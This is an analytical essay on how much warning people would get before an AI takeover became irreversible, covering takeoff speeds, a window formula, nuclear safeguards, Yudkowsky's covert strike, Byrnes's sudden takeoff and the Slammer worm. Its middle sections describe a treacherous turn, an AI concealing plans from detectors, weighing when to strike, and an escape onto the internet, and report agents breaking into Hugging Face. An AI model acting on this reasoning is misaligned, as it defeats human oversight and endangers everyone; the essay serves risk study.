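# The time between warning and irreversibility in AI takeover scenarios

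## What the window is and how to measure it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. Proposed scenarios range from an attack lasting hours to a handover of decisions lasting decades. In most of them, people have some time in which they could still notice the danger and stop it. This window opens at the first sign of the threat that someone could detect and closes at the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome.

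A takeover is different from a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. A few copies of a model running on stolen servers might count as a loss of control but would fall far short of a takeover. Such a loss of control could grow into a takeover, though, and how long that takes would matter a great deal.

Much of the worry about AI policy is that it will move too slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a typical argument that advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in under a decade, while human thinking and institutional schedules will still limit how fast decisions are made. One of its examples is that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results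 came out, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Whether a 15-day notice period is slow depends on how quickly the threat matures. The notice period makes almost no difference if the threat takes five years to mature, but it uses up all the available time if the threat takes two weeks. Any claim that an institution is fast enough or too slow therefore has to be tested against the length of the window.

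*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, records an argument that optimists make about time. They argue that self-improving AI needs massive, specialized computing infrastructure, which takes years to build, so a fast takeover is impossible and society has time to observe, debate and respond. Pessimists point out that institutions are slow too. Both could be right, so settling the disagreement requires comparing how long the infrastructure takes to build with how long institutions take to respond.

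### Four moments and one condition

Four moments matter for the comparison:

1. A sign of the threat becomes detectable.
2. Someone with the authority to act understands it.
3. An action that works is complete.
4. The outcome can no longer change.

The window runs from the first detectable sign to the point of no return. Response time runs from the same sign to the completion of an action that works, and it includes noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. People keep control if

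response time < window.

Since both intervals start at the same moment, this only means that the action must finish before the outcome becomes fixed. Measuring the two separately is still useful because the evidence for each is different. We can roughly estimate how fast a threat could grow from engineering and economics, and how fast people act from the history of regulation and emergencies.

The window opens when a sign is *detectable*, whether or not anyone detects it. If a log file records the first suspicious login on January 1 and nobody opens the file until March 1, two months of response time have been lost. Understanding counts only once it reaches someone with authority. An engineer who understands the problem on the first day but has no power to shut anything down still has to persuade someone who does. Passing a law completes the response only if the law, once enforced, stops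 the threat.

Suppose the window is 180 days. People take 60 days to notice the warning sign, 45 to understand it, 60 to decide what to do and 30 to do it. No single step looks unreasonably slow, but together they take 195 days, so people miss the deadline by 15 days.

The window can also have zero length. An AI that hid its intentions until it was sure of winning might give its first detectable sign after the point of no return. No response would then be fast enough, and only measures already in place would help.

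### The point of no return comes before the takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so matters more than the later day when AI systems are ordering people about and controlling the police and the army. The earlier date might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI. Kokotajlo's concern was practical. Someone who spends years on a career plan that produces results late could finish before the takeover and still be too late to prevent it.

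In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has a superhuman AI agent safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, that is, how to make it pursue what people want. Other groups will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose those systems. Conquest might then take years, but nothing people do in those years will change the result.

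In another example, many weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, with no superhuman agent among them, and capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques. So much money depends on the technology that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow it down or keep AI out of positions of power. In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise. Propaganda has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

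The window closes for different reasons in these cases. With the confined agent, it closes because of a rival's schedule. With the profitable economy and the poisoned debate, the machines might still be quite easy to stop physically, but people have lost the capacity to decide to stop them. This complicates the condition above, because the same political paralysis seems to count twice, both lengthening the response time and bringing the point of no return forward.

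A critic in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but objected that the post treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it belongs to a planner's map of the world. The critic gave the example of trying to stop a falling one-kilogram ball from hitting the ground. When it becomes too late depends on what is available to stop the ball. A net that can absorb 49 kilogram-meters per second of momentum works for the first five seconds of the fall, and a net twice as strong works for the first ten. It would therefore be odd to treat the deadline as known and use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

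Kokotajlo replied that the post had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group with some influence that could shrink. The critic countered that people lose influence over the future in many ways at once, and that there was no reason to expect those losses to lead to a single event that a historian could date. Anyone pessimistic enough could say that humanity had lost some of its chances when OpenAI was founded, or in 1960, or when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that the definition counts only the influence people have now, which excludes earlier losses, and offered to label the idea a toy model if the post went forward for revision. The original post had already allowed that control might fade over several years.

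The critic is right about the logic, but the concept is still usable if each point of no return is defined for a specific action, as the last moment at which that action, if complete, would still work. For example, people can check the claim that "the window for switching off the data center closes when the AI has copies elsewhere." To check the claim that "the window closes in 2028", they would first need to know what action was planned. Specifying the action also removes the double counting, because the time it takes to win a political argument is then part of the response, and the point of no return depends only on whether the completed action would work.

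### Irreversibility comes in degrees

Undoing something usually gets harder over time, rather than becoming impossible all at once as the phrase "point of no return" suggests. People usually stop being willing to accept the effort and losses involved well before reversal becomes impossible.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes two points on this scale. A laboratory might notice an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down with almost no effort or loss. An AI that had hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them might be quite difficult to eradicate. Between these points, a company could shut down a computing center that hospitals and banks depend on in an afternoon, but doing so would cause enormous harm. Governments could disconnect machines in fifty countries if all fifty agreed. It is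 only at the far end of the scale that no action would work, however much people were willing to sacrifice.

One threat can therefore have several windows. For example, a developer might be able to stop an escaped AI by closing a single account in the first three days. Switching off a whole region of servers might work for the first three months, and a shutdown joined by every major country for about a year. People willing to accept more disruption have more time to act, but they also need more of it, because disruptive measures involve ministers, treaties and arguments about compensation. Giving up an early, less disruptive option in the hope of using a drastic one later increases both the time available and the time needed, and quite possibly increases the time needed by more.

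Political will is the hardest thing to place on this scale. A 2025 essay, *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn off powerful AI systems but have too little geopolitical will to do it. The essay argues that this point is about as hard to recover from as the physical kind, and likely to arrive first. One commenter objected that a lack of political will isn't a point of no return, because the will could come back within a year, for instance after AI has wrecked the job market. The author replied that the essay meant a deeper condition, in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern is left.

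That answer seems to me to narrow the claim a good deal.

If decision-makers lack the will to act but might regain it, the wait is a long delay in deciding and counts as part of the response time. The window closes only when no body able to decide remains.

### Takeoff length and window length

The best-known estimates of how much time people would have concern the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for people to adapt and respond. A moderate one lasts months or years and allows some response, though nobody could be confident it would be enough. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and Bostrom writes that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." People could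 do little except rely on preparations they had already made.

Other writers include the opportunity to respond in their definition of takeoff. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which leaves no opportunity for human intervention, from a soft one, which leaves a significant amount. This is convenient for a risk model, but it relies on longer takeoffs having longer windows, and a window can be long when the takeoff is fast or short when it is slow.

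A slow takeoff can still leave a short window if clear signs come late. If a takeoff lasted ten years but its first clear sign came six months before the point of no return, the window would be six months. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. On this view, people see each advance at work in the economy before the next big one arrives. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to a scenario in which capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories and spread slowly outside them. Outsiders would then see little until a company decided to release something. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could reasonably come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster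 than usual. He acknowledges that the argument is inconclusive, but if it holds, a government relying on growth figures would get its warning too late.

A fast takeoff, on the other hand, can be followed by a long wait, because an AI that became brilliant in a week would still have to get things built. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes this point against fast-takeoff arguments. It argues that anyone who expects such a takeoff to run on new physical technology must explain how the AI could finish the necessary experiments quickly and avoid delays at chokepoints, the steps through which everything has to pass. The paper makes an exception for digital work, where tests can be quick and chokepoints absent. That exception is broad, since it includes writing better software and breaking into computers.

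The time an AI spends waiting for factories lengthens the window only if people can still win during that time. Optimists argue that slow construction leaves time for debate, and this condition is the weak step in their argument. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined agent, the conquest takes years, but the delay helps no one. If the AI depends on human workers to run its power plants, and those workers can find out what they are working for and stop, two years of building might be a two-year window. If it already has workers who will not or cannot stop, people have lost, and the two years are only the time they take to notice the full extent of the loss.

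### A threat that grows exponentially

Some threats have a size that someone could count, such as the number of infected computers or of robots able to build more robots. If such a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the length of the window follows from three numbers. Call the size at which people could first detect the threat *D*, the size at which they can no longer stop it *N*, and the doubling time *T*. After a time *t* the threat has grown from *D* to *D* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to *N* and solving for *t* gives

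window = doubling time × log₂(size at no return ÷ size when detectable).

The logarithm is the number of doublings. If people could detect a threat at one thousandth of the size at which it becomes unstoppable, the window would be about ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. That is ten weeks if the threat doubles every week, and ten years if it doubles every year, which is enough time for several elections and a treaty. The thousandfold ratio is a round number chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one for an AI threat.

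Earlier detection lengthens the window less than one would hope. If the threat doubles in size every week and better monitoring catches it at half the previous size, the window grows by only one week, from ten to eleven. Detection alone would extend the window to twenty weeks only if people spotted the threat at about a thousandth of the previous size. Slowing the growth is much more effective. Any measure that lengthens the doubling time to two weeks from the start would also extend the window from ten weeks to twenty.

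The same arithmetic applies when only some of the infected machines are destroyed. Destroying half of them sets the threat back by one doubling, which is a week in the fast case. Destroying 99% delays it by between six and seven weeks, if the survivors keep growing at the same rate. To work, an action has to remove nearly all of the infected machines or slow their growth.

An official who judges urgency by the threat's present size will feel fairly comfortable for most of the ten weeks. Halfway through, the threat has reached about 3% of the size at which it becomes unstoppable, and after nine weeks it has reached half. The FDA's 15-day notice period, which would matter little in the ten-year case, would let the threat grow more than fourfold.

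The estimated window depends far more on the doubling time than on the exact sizes. Using a ratio of a million instead of a thousand only doubles the window, while using a doubling time of a week instead of a year makes it about fifty times shorter. But the formula assumes a steady doubling time, which real threats may not have. An AI that got better at spreading would speed up, and one that ran out of vulnerable computers would slow down. Some threats, such as a government's growing reliance on AI advice, also have no obvious size to put into the formula.

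### How nuclear inspectors use the same comparison

Nuclear inspectors already plan around a window of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programs into weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "conversion time" for each form of material, the time a country would need to turn it into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

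| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already in metal form | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months |

A monthly inspection could catch the diversion of low-enriched uranium well before a country could turn it into bomb components. But a country could divert plutonium metal the day after one inspection and finish the components well before the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency also sets a threshold quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb.

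The IAEA's estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The agency assumes, even without evidence, that the country has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. An equally cautious estimate for AI would assume that the system had already done everything it could without giving a sign.

The precedent, however, sets aside no time for governments to respond. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, and it may be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. An alarm on the last day of conversion would meet this guideline. Governments would then have only the time the country needs to assemble the device, plus any time left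 over from the pessimistic assumptions, to understand the alarm, decide what to do and do it.

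## A covert strike that leaves hours or no warning

In the most pessimistic account of an AI takeover, nobody finds any traces of the preparations, and the first sign of the attack is people dying. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can expect a secret bomb program to leave traces, such as missing nuclear material or an undeclared building. Without such traces, the time between warning and irreversibility would be close to zero, and a government that could respond in two weeks would be no better off than one that needed two years.

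### Yudkowsky's scenario

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, will kill everyone if people build it on the current path.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI far smarter than any person gets access to the internet, places orders with ordinary companies, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do the small amount of manual work it needs. This produces the first of a series of microscopic machines that can copy themselves. The machines spread around the world unnoticed and then strike everywhere at once. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the text, losing to such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone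 on Earth falling over dead "within the same second."

Yudkowsky presents the example as a lower bound on what something much smarter than people could do. He argues that it would probably find a better method that nobody has thought of. Proving the tiny machines impossible would therefore refute the example but not the argument. Relying on an unknown method also makes the argument hard to test, because nobody can estimate how long that method would take.

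Even a covert strike takes time to prepare. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* allows a few weeks to obtain the materials and a few days for the machines to start multiplying. The window is short because the attack becomes visible only near its end, after perhaps a month.

*AGI Ruin* puts most of the danger in what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try." Most safety engineering relies on investigating accidents and changing the design. Developers can do this with weak systems because they survive their mistakes, but the first serious mistake with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to do it.

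Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they respond to the intuition that taking over the world requires a whole society. A company that has trained one capable system can immediately run as many copies as its computers will hold. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, the month OpenAI released it. So they expect a million copies to exist soon after AI becomes smart enough for a million copies to take over.

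They also don't expect the AI to build its own industry before it acts. It could use existing computers, robots and laboratories to make better ones until it became self-sufficient, able to keep itself going without human labor. This version depends less on a single spectacular invention. The physical stage might last quite a while, but much of it would look like ordinary business.

### The treacherous turn

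Both versions need the AI to keep its intentions secret until it is ready. Nick Bostrom gave this behavior its usual name, the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence*. If a system has goals that its developers would not accept, and understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out, its best course is to behave well while it is weak and act on those goals only when it no longer expects anyone to be able to stop it. Good conduct in tests is therefore poor evidence that a system is friendly, because a hostile system that understood the tests would behave the same way.

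Bostrom imagines a long period in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents through bad judgment, and each smarter generation causes fewer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and this holds in every case they can check until a system is smart enough to gain from misleading them.

The formula for exponential threats is also no help against an attacker that chooses when to be seen. If an AI becomes detectable only once it is unstoppable, no doublings remain between detection and irreversibility, so the window is zero even if the threat took ten years to grow.

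But waiting carries risks for the AI. *AGI Ruin* describes a system weighing whether it would learn enough in another month to justify the delay. Suppose such a system puts its chance of winning at 60% if it strikes today and 65% if it strikes in a month. If there is a 5% chance that its developers catch or replace it during that month, its overall chance of winning by waiting is 0.95 × 65%, or 61.75%, so it should wait. If that risk is 10%, its chance falls to 58.5%, so it should strike now, even with a 40% chance of failing.

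These numbers are invented, but the pressure to act soon is realistic. AI companies replace their models often, and Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. An AI under this pressure might attack before it was sure of winning. If the attack failed, any survivors would have the warning that a treacherous turn is meant to prevent.

### Staying hidden

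An AI has a reason to hide its intentions only if it has long-term goals, since a system that cared only about today's task would gain little from years of good behavior. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, notes in a post on Yudkowsky's scenario that an AI might not have such goals, but that without them it would have less reason to seek control of the world's resources. Assuming that an AI wants to take over therefore more or less implies that it would want to hide this.

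Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, thinks an AI would need only four types of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from people, and planning and coordinating with other agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing Irving's essay in TIME). He thinks concealment is increasingly common in the latest and most capable models, and that all four skills are very close to what companies deliberately train for.

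Developers look for hidden intentions by watching what models do and examining their internals. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that using these methods in training undermines them. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, the model may have fewer bad thoughts, or it may have learned to think them in a form the detector misses.

Running many copies of a model makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose a model runs as 200,000 copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something that reveals the plan. That gives one slip every five days on average. If the slips are independent, the chance of a month without any is about 0.25%.

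Copies of a single model are unlikely to be independent, though, and might all stay silent in the same situations. A slip also helps only if somebody recognizes it, and a chatbot that announced a plan to conquer the world would look much like one that was malfunctioning or writing fiction. Complete concealment therefore seems less likely than scattered signs that nobody takes seriously. In that case the window would have opened earlier, but people would not have understood the signs while it was open.

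### Preparing without visible work

An AI running in a data center could plan an attack without anyone noticing. To carry it out, it needs physical things that people or machines have to make, move and test. Cells take time to grow, chemicals take time to react, and new machines rarely work the first time.

Yudkowsky expects a much smarter mind to need far fewer experiments. Critics used to object that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in almost everything, might not be able to work out how proteins fold. *AGI Ruin* notes that this objection became less common after 2020, when AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins accurately.

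The example only partly supports Yudkowsky. AlphaFold 2 learned from more than a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. It showed that computation can replace experiments where plenty of data exists. An AI designing a kind of machine that nobody has built would have much less data to learn from.

It is also not known whether the machines are possible. Yudkowsky relies on theoretical analysis of the minimum that advanced nanotechnology (engineering with atomic precision) could achieve, and nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, many people consider both nanotechnology and superintelligence improbable, and the combination even more so.

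The same essay explains why the scenario needs something so exotic. The AI must be able to prepare the attack quickly and keep it hidden until the end. The attack must kill too quickly for anyone to retaliate and leave the AI able to run without human labor. Ordinary robots could eventually do the killing and the labor, but people would see the factories and could attack them before they were finished.

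The essay also describes a takeover without nanotechnology, in which an AI secretly takes control of one country and rules it through human puppets. The AI then has robots build more robots, which might take around a year, before it attacks everyone else. The robot industry would need to approach the size of the world economy, and the essay acknowledges that it could be hard to hide. Other countries would have something like a year, rather than hours, in which they might notice and act.

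The AI would also face a first critical try of its own, because it could rehearse a cyberattack repeatedly on test computers but could not rehearse killing everyone. If it only partly succeeded, billions of survivors would know it was hostile. It would therefore have good reason to run physical tests first, and people can detect such tests.

### An AI that killed everyone would lose its power supply

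AI Impacts raises the more basic problem that if everyone died today, the AI would probably stop running too. People run the grid that powers data centers and make the replacements for parts that break. The post gives the specialized chips that run AI a working life of about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which each step depends on a few firms and on skills that engineers learn from one another and seldom write down.

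The AI might be able to work all this out for itself, but it couldn't be sure without testing. AI Impacts argues that such a test would be much easier to detect than a lie. It might be close to impossible to tell whether a superintelligent system is deceiving its developers, but it is fairly easy to see that it is making computer chips or maintaining its own power grid. The AI could instead try to persuade or enslave the workers it needed, but they are spread across many countries, and it would need all of them to cooperate.

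One reader replied that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side. An AI that wanted to survive would look for ways around each obstacle, and the reader thought several partial solutions were obvious. The reader agreed that the AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

The surviving equipment would not all fail at once. In the comments under *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on sudden takeoffs, a skeptic who had expected logistics to be the main obstacle for a superintelligence conceded that an AI running on off-grid solar panels could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. The slow pace would hardly matter with nobody left to interfere. The AI would need enough robots, power and spare chips to get through the first few years, much less than a complete modern economy.

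Yudkowsky and Soares answer more simply that the AI would keep using human infrastructure until it had a replacement. This removes the suicide problem, but it means the AI would not strike soon after becoming capable. It would have to wait while somebody built the replacement, and people might discover its intentions at any time before then.

How much that helps depends on who does the building. AI Impacts assumes that an AI testing its own supply chain would stand out, but it would stand out far less if companies were already automating power stations and chip factories for profit. People would then run the AI's tests for it, fix whatever failed and publish the results. The AI would only have to hide what it planned to do with the robots, not the robots themselves. The essay on robotic infrastructure makes a similar exception for a world in which every household owns a robot.

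Self-preservation is therefore a strong reason for an AI not to strike today, but that reason weakens as machines learn to do more jobs without people. It also applies only to an AI that wants to survive, as AI Impacts acknowledges by comparing the remaining risk to murder-suicide.

### Whether weaker systems would fail first

Before any AI can take over, there will presumably be many that cannot, and some of those may try anyway. A clumsy attempt would give people early warning. *MIRI Conversations*, a summary of debates over the speed of progress, divides opinion into gradualists, such as Paul Christiano, and catastrophists, such as Yudkowsky. Gradualists expect progress without sudden jumps, which would give people years of experience with systems that are dangerous but beatable.

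Yudkowsky doubts that the experience would carry over, because one of the problems that come with greater intelligence is an urge to fool the developers. If that urge appears about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of the others will appear only in systems already inclined to hide them. Some situations may also be impossible to rehearse realistically. A weak model in a test can only act out a successful escape, so a strong model would face the real choice for the first time when it could succeed.

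A visible failure might even make matters worse if developers responded by retraining the model until it stopped trying to escape. The retrained model could have given up the idea, or it could be waiting for a better opportunity. *AGI Ruin* warns that problems fixed once may return in stronger systems. Catching one dangerous model also wouldn't stop a competitor from building another. Yudkowsky thinks that if DeepMind refused to run a system it had caught plotting, Facebook's AI laboratory might destroy the world two years later.

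Weaker systems have already misbehaved in public, most notably in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This makes it hard to argue that people would see nothing before a successful strike. Yudkowsky's argument could still hold, because it concerns the final system, which might behave perfectly until it won. But the argument would then also depend on people and their institutions failing to act on how earlier systems behaved.

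### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies how AI might imitate the brain's learning methods, expects that large language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will discover a different kind of AI that does. Most researchers who expect warnings from weaker systems assume instead that today's language models will improve step by step into superintelligence.

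Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. Its basic design fits into a fairly small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers haven't found yet. Once they understood it, one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system as capable as a person.

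Byrnes guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence, which outperforms people at nearly everything. Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of fifteen. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models become superintelligent, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and thinks a single training run might complete it, perhaps within a week.

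Developers would have little reason to release such a system while they were still building it. It would cost so little to develop that they wouldn't need customers, and engineers could spend their time making it much better instead of preparing a product. Byrnes's central expectation is that a superintelligence escapes onto the internet in a world much like today's. He expects it to be able to survive without people almost as soon as it exists, after very little preparation, partly because there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies.

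The window might technically be as long as two years, because researchers could be publishing the method during that time, but their work would look like any other obscure line of research. Governments that monitored every large data center would miss the training, which tens of thousands of groups could do elsewhere. Even if one group had a secret lead and spent all of it on testing, Byrnes thinks this would slow the takeoff by months at best.

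The commenter who wrote the longest reply accepts that a new method might appear but expects early versions to be inefficient. Developers would therefore run them on huge clusters of computers and combine them with language models to get results sooner. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research in this way more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, and that automation would be hard to miss.

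Byrnes answers this kind of objection by asking what would hold progress back. Byrnes cannot think of an obstacle that would leave the new method good enough to impress people but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. The commenter suggests that inefficiency could do this, because the first versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and closing that gap would take a while.

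Both camps cite board games, which offer some evidence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's views, points out that AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. The commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* points out that programs took many years to get through the human range in chess and Go. Both descriptions are accurate, because professionals occupy only the top of that range. People watching amateur-level Go programs had years of notice that machines were improving, but only about a year once the machines could challenge professionals.

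Hardware could also slow a takeoff. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of sudden-takeoff arguments, expects software alone to bring roughly a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months before further progress requires slow, expensive hardware changes. That is frighteningly fast, but much slower than the ten-thousandfold improvement in a few days that the commenter attributes to some takeoff stories.

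Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain everyday research aids, comparable to programming software, looks weaker than it did in 2025. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving called the current models "incredibly good at software engineering" and expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If language models do lead to superintelligence, the most dangerous systems will probably come from a few famous companies, and people will know which companies to watch. A sudden jump would still be possible, because language models might discover Byrnes's new method themselves.

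### Irving on learning the answers too late

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) makes a case for acting early that doesn't depend on a covert strike. Irving puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, a rough figure that reflects how several of the most basic debates about AI and its safety are unresolved. Irving expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and therefore calls for a pause in AI development now.

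In Reed's interview, Irving says the answers might come so late because all the evidence companies have about their safety methods comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and nobody can collect data from beyond that point in advance.

Irving gives a small example from DeepMind, where a team trained a model called Sparrow around 2022 to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. It did fairly well. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The good behavior had not carried over to a new kind of task. The team could see the poems and change the training, but the same kind of failure in a superintelligent system might be irreversible.

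Unlike Yudkowsky's covert strike, in which people see no signs, Irving's scenario might have plenty of signs, but experts would still disagree about what they meant when the time to act ran out. Strictly, the problem is a long response time rather than a short window, because understanding the signs is part of responding. People could therefore shorten the response by agreeing beforehand to act on incomplete evidence. Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow AI development if they agreed to.

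### What must be true for the window to be hours

For a strike to leave people only hours to respond, everything the AI did beforehand must have looked normal to everyone who saw any of it, from the developers who tested it to the companies that filled its orders. This is most plausible if the AI needs very little from the physical world, or if people are already building what it needs for their own reasons.

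The AI must also be able to manage without people after the strike. If it still depends on grid operators and chip engineers, it has to control them instead of killing them, and they might find out who they are working for. The strike has to disable everyone who could respond before any of them does. An AI that ran in only a few data centers could lose to a handful of people who cut the power. The scenario also requires that no earlier system failed in a way that persuaded every developer to change course.

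If these four conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be about 41%. But they are not independent, because an AI with a large enough advantage over people might meet the first three at once, while one with a modest advantage could easily fail any of them. The size of that advantage depends on how far AI improves before anyone reacts, so the dispute over sudden takeoffs is very important here.

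If takeoff is as sudden as Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect, preparations have to be made before any warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a world in which transformative AI arrives while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away, and all safety theory must be ready by then without any trial and error. A few hours of warning would help only if suppliers already refused suspicious orders automatically, or if data center staff could cut the power without asking permission.

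## An AI that copies itself across the internet

If an AI spread openly from computer to computer, people would soon see that something was wrong, so the AI would lack a covert attacker's main advantage. People might still be too slow to stop it from spreading. But losing a few hours would matter less than in a strike that kills everyone, because people can usually repair an infected computer.

No AI is known to have spread this way on a large scale. The best measurements of very fast spread come from older and much simpler software.

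### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to others without anyone's help. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003, through a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from the traffic that reached several networks, including an otherwise unused one at the University of Wisconsin that logged everything sent to it.

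In the first minute, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and think the true number was higher. Slammer contained no code to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led airlines to cancel flights, caused cash machines to fail and disrupted elections.

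Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. They could do this with little disruption because the traffic was easy to recognize and used a channel that carried little else of importance. Blocking it relieved the overloaded networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could.

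If people could have detected the worm once it had infected 100 machines, and wanted to protect at least half of about 75,000 vulnerable ones, the window formula gives them about 73 seconds to act. The point of no return would have been 37,500 infections, between eight and nine doublings after detection. Detecting the very first infection would have extended the window to 129 seconds, but a response that took an hour would still have been too slow by a factor of about 28.

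The formula assumes a steady doubling every 8.5 seconds, which would have taken the worm from one machine to 90% of the vulnerable ones in a little over two minutes. It actually spread somewhat more slowly because copies increasingly contacted machines that were already infected, and because they clogged the networks they were spreading through. This added only minutes, and the operators needed most of an hour.

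Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. On the same assumptions, the window for responding to it was between six and seven hours, so a response within an hour would have been quick enough. But Code Red spread through web servers, and Moore and colleagues warn that blocking a commonly used service such as the web could do more harm than the worm, so the extra hours would have helped only people who had an action worth taking.

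Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms as fast as Slammer have to be automatic. *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy blog post about their study, likewise said the only hope was automatic shutdown procedures that many networks had already installed.

Administrators had a much longer opportunity to act beforehand. Researchers discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw was announced. If the announcement counts as the first sign of the threat, administrators had six months to install the patch, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it.

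### Fast spread and permanent harm

Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and Microsoft's patch kept it from coming back. After about two minutes it was too late to prevent most infections, but the worm could still be removed at any time.

Nicholas Weaver, who co-wrote the study, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center release that a slightly larger version of the program could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected. That version would presumably have spread about as fast, and any files without backups would have been permanently lost.

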